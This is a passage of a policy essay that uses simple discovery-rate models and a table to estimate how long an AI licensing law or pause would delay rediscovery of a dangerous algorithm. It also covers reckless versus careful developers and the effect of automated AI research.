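A simple model can illustrate how long a restriction might delay a discovery. Suppose twenty groups are looking for the same algorithm and each has a 2% chance a year of finding it. Treated as a constant rate, their combined rate of discovery is r = 20 × 0.02, or 0.4 a year. There is then a 50% chance that at least one group finds the algorithm within ln(2)/r, or 1.7 years. If a law removes 80% of the effort, four groups remain, r falls to 0.08 and this median wait rises to 8.7 years.

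This calculation assumes that the problem never gets easier, but cheaper chips and new results in neuroscience or mathematics would help the remaining groups. If each group's chance grows by 30% a year, the median wait becomes ln(1 + g × ln(2)/r)/g, where g is ln(1.3), or about 0.26. The median is then about 1.4 years without the law and 4.5 years with it, so the delay caused by the law falls from about 7 years to about 3.

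| How each group's chance changes | Median with 20 groups | Median with 4 groups | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.7 years | 8.7 years | 6.9 years |
| Grows 30% a year | 1.4 years | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |
| Grows 30% a year without the law, 15% with it | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 4.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 1.1 years | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |

The third row covers the case where the law also slows outside progress. Some of the 30% growth would have come from other groups learning from papers by the sixteen groups that had to stop. The law would have less effect on growth from cheaper chips.

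The model assumes that all the groups are equally able and search independently. Merton thought that one scientific genius could do the work of a considerable number of other scientists, so the delay would be much shorter if the best researchers were in the four groups that continued. The delay would be longer if those groups all tried the same approach and it failed. The model also leaves out leakage, which would add new groups abroad.

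The result depends heavily on how close the idea is to discovery. A combined rate of 0.4 gives a 33% chance of discovery in the first year, compared with 10% in Clancy's example of an important idea. At Clancy's rate, the median wait would be 6.6 years without the law and, if the chance stayed constant, 33 years with it. Licensing would therefore have its greatest effect on remote ideas, which regulators are also least likely to recognise.

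A median also doesn't show the risk of an early discovery. Even if the chances stayed constant, there would be a 13% chance that one of the four remaining groups made the discovery within 1.7 years, the median wait without any law.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a competitor that can both learn from the leader and do its own research, and that is six months behind when an AI pause begins. In one version, 61% of the competitor's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it initially needs 9.1 months to catch up. If no ideas spread and the competitor's own research makes up the difference, the catch-up time shrinks faster, falling to 28% of its original length after 24 months, compared with 48% in the main version, because the competitor's own research grows with its computing power and the spread of ideas does not. Secrecy would therefore protect a lead poorly against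 a competitor that could do the research itself and was acquiring more chips.

### Whether the next discoverer would be less careful

Even if licensing would cause some delay, opponents can object that careful researchers would obey the law while reckless ones carried on. Suppose sixteen of the twenty groups are careful and four are reckless, and only the careful ones stop. If any group makes the discovery, the chance that it is a reckless one rises from 20% without the law to 100% with it.

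Suppose also that a discovery leads to catastrophe 10% of the time when a careful group makes it and 30% of the time when a reckless group does. The overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%, without the law and 30% with it. To compensate, the delay would have to reduce the danger from a reckless group by more than half. But if careful groups were hardly safer, with a risk of 25%, the overall risk without the law would be 26%, and a small reduction would be enough.

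Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much safer the careful groups are. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so they see little benefit in letting a careful company build it first. Someone who thinks the leading companies have made real progress on alignment has more reason to worry about who would build it instead.

Supporters of delay reply that in the extra years, safety researchers might learn to detect deception in AI systems, and governments could track down unregistered chips and agree on what to do in an emergency. For this to help, the reckless group would have to adopt the new safety methods, or others would need defences that worked without its cooperation. Safety researchers would also need permission to experiment with capable systems.

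Three years may not be enough, because Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can build ASI safely, which they say could take decades. In the model, a law that removed 80% of the effort would fall far short of that if outside progress continued at 30% a year. Even removing 99% would leave a rate of 0.004 and a median wait of about 14.6 years, which is less time than developers might need.

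### Faster rediscovery by machines

Automated research could shorten all these delays. AI agents already do part of the work of AI research, and Scher and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 in which independent experts' median dates for AI systems automating it ranged from 2028 to 2033.

If automation doubled each group's chance of success every year, as in the last row of the table, the law would delay the discovery by less than two years. A single large improvement would have a similar effect. If agents made all groups five times as productive and their chances of success then stayed constant, the median wait would be about four months without the law and 1.7 years with it. The wait would still be five times as long under the law, but the delay would be only about 16 months.

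Agents might also make parallel discovery more common. Many groups would use the same few models, trained on much the same papers, and those models might suggest similar experiments to them. A rumour that a method had worked would be especially useful, because a group could set thousands of agents to reconstruct the method. But agents with the same blind spots could all miss an unusual idea, and its discovery might then still depend on one person who looked elsewhere.
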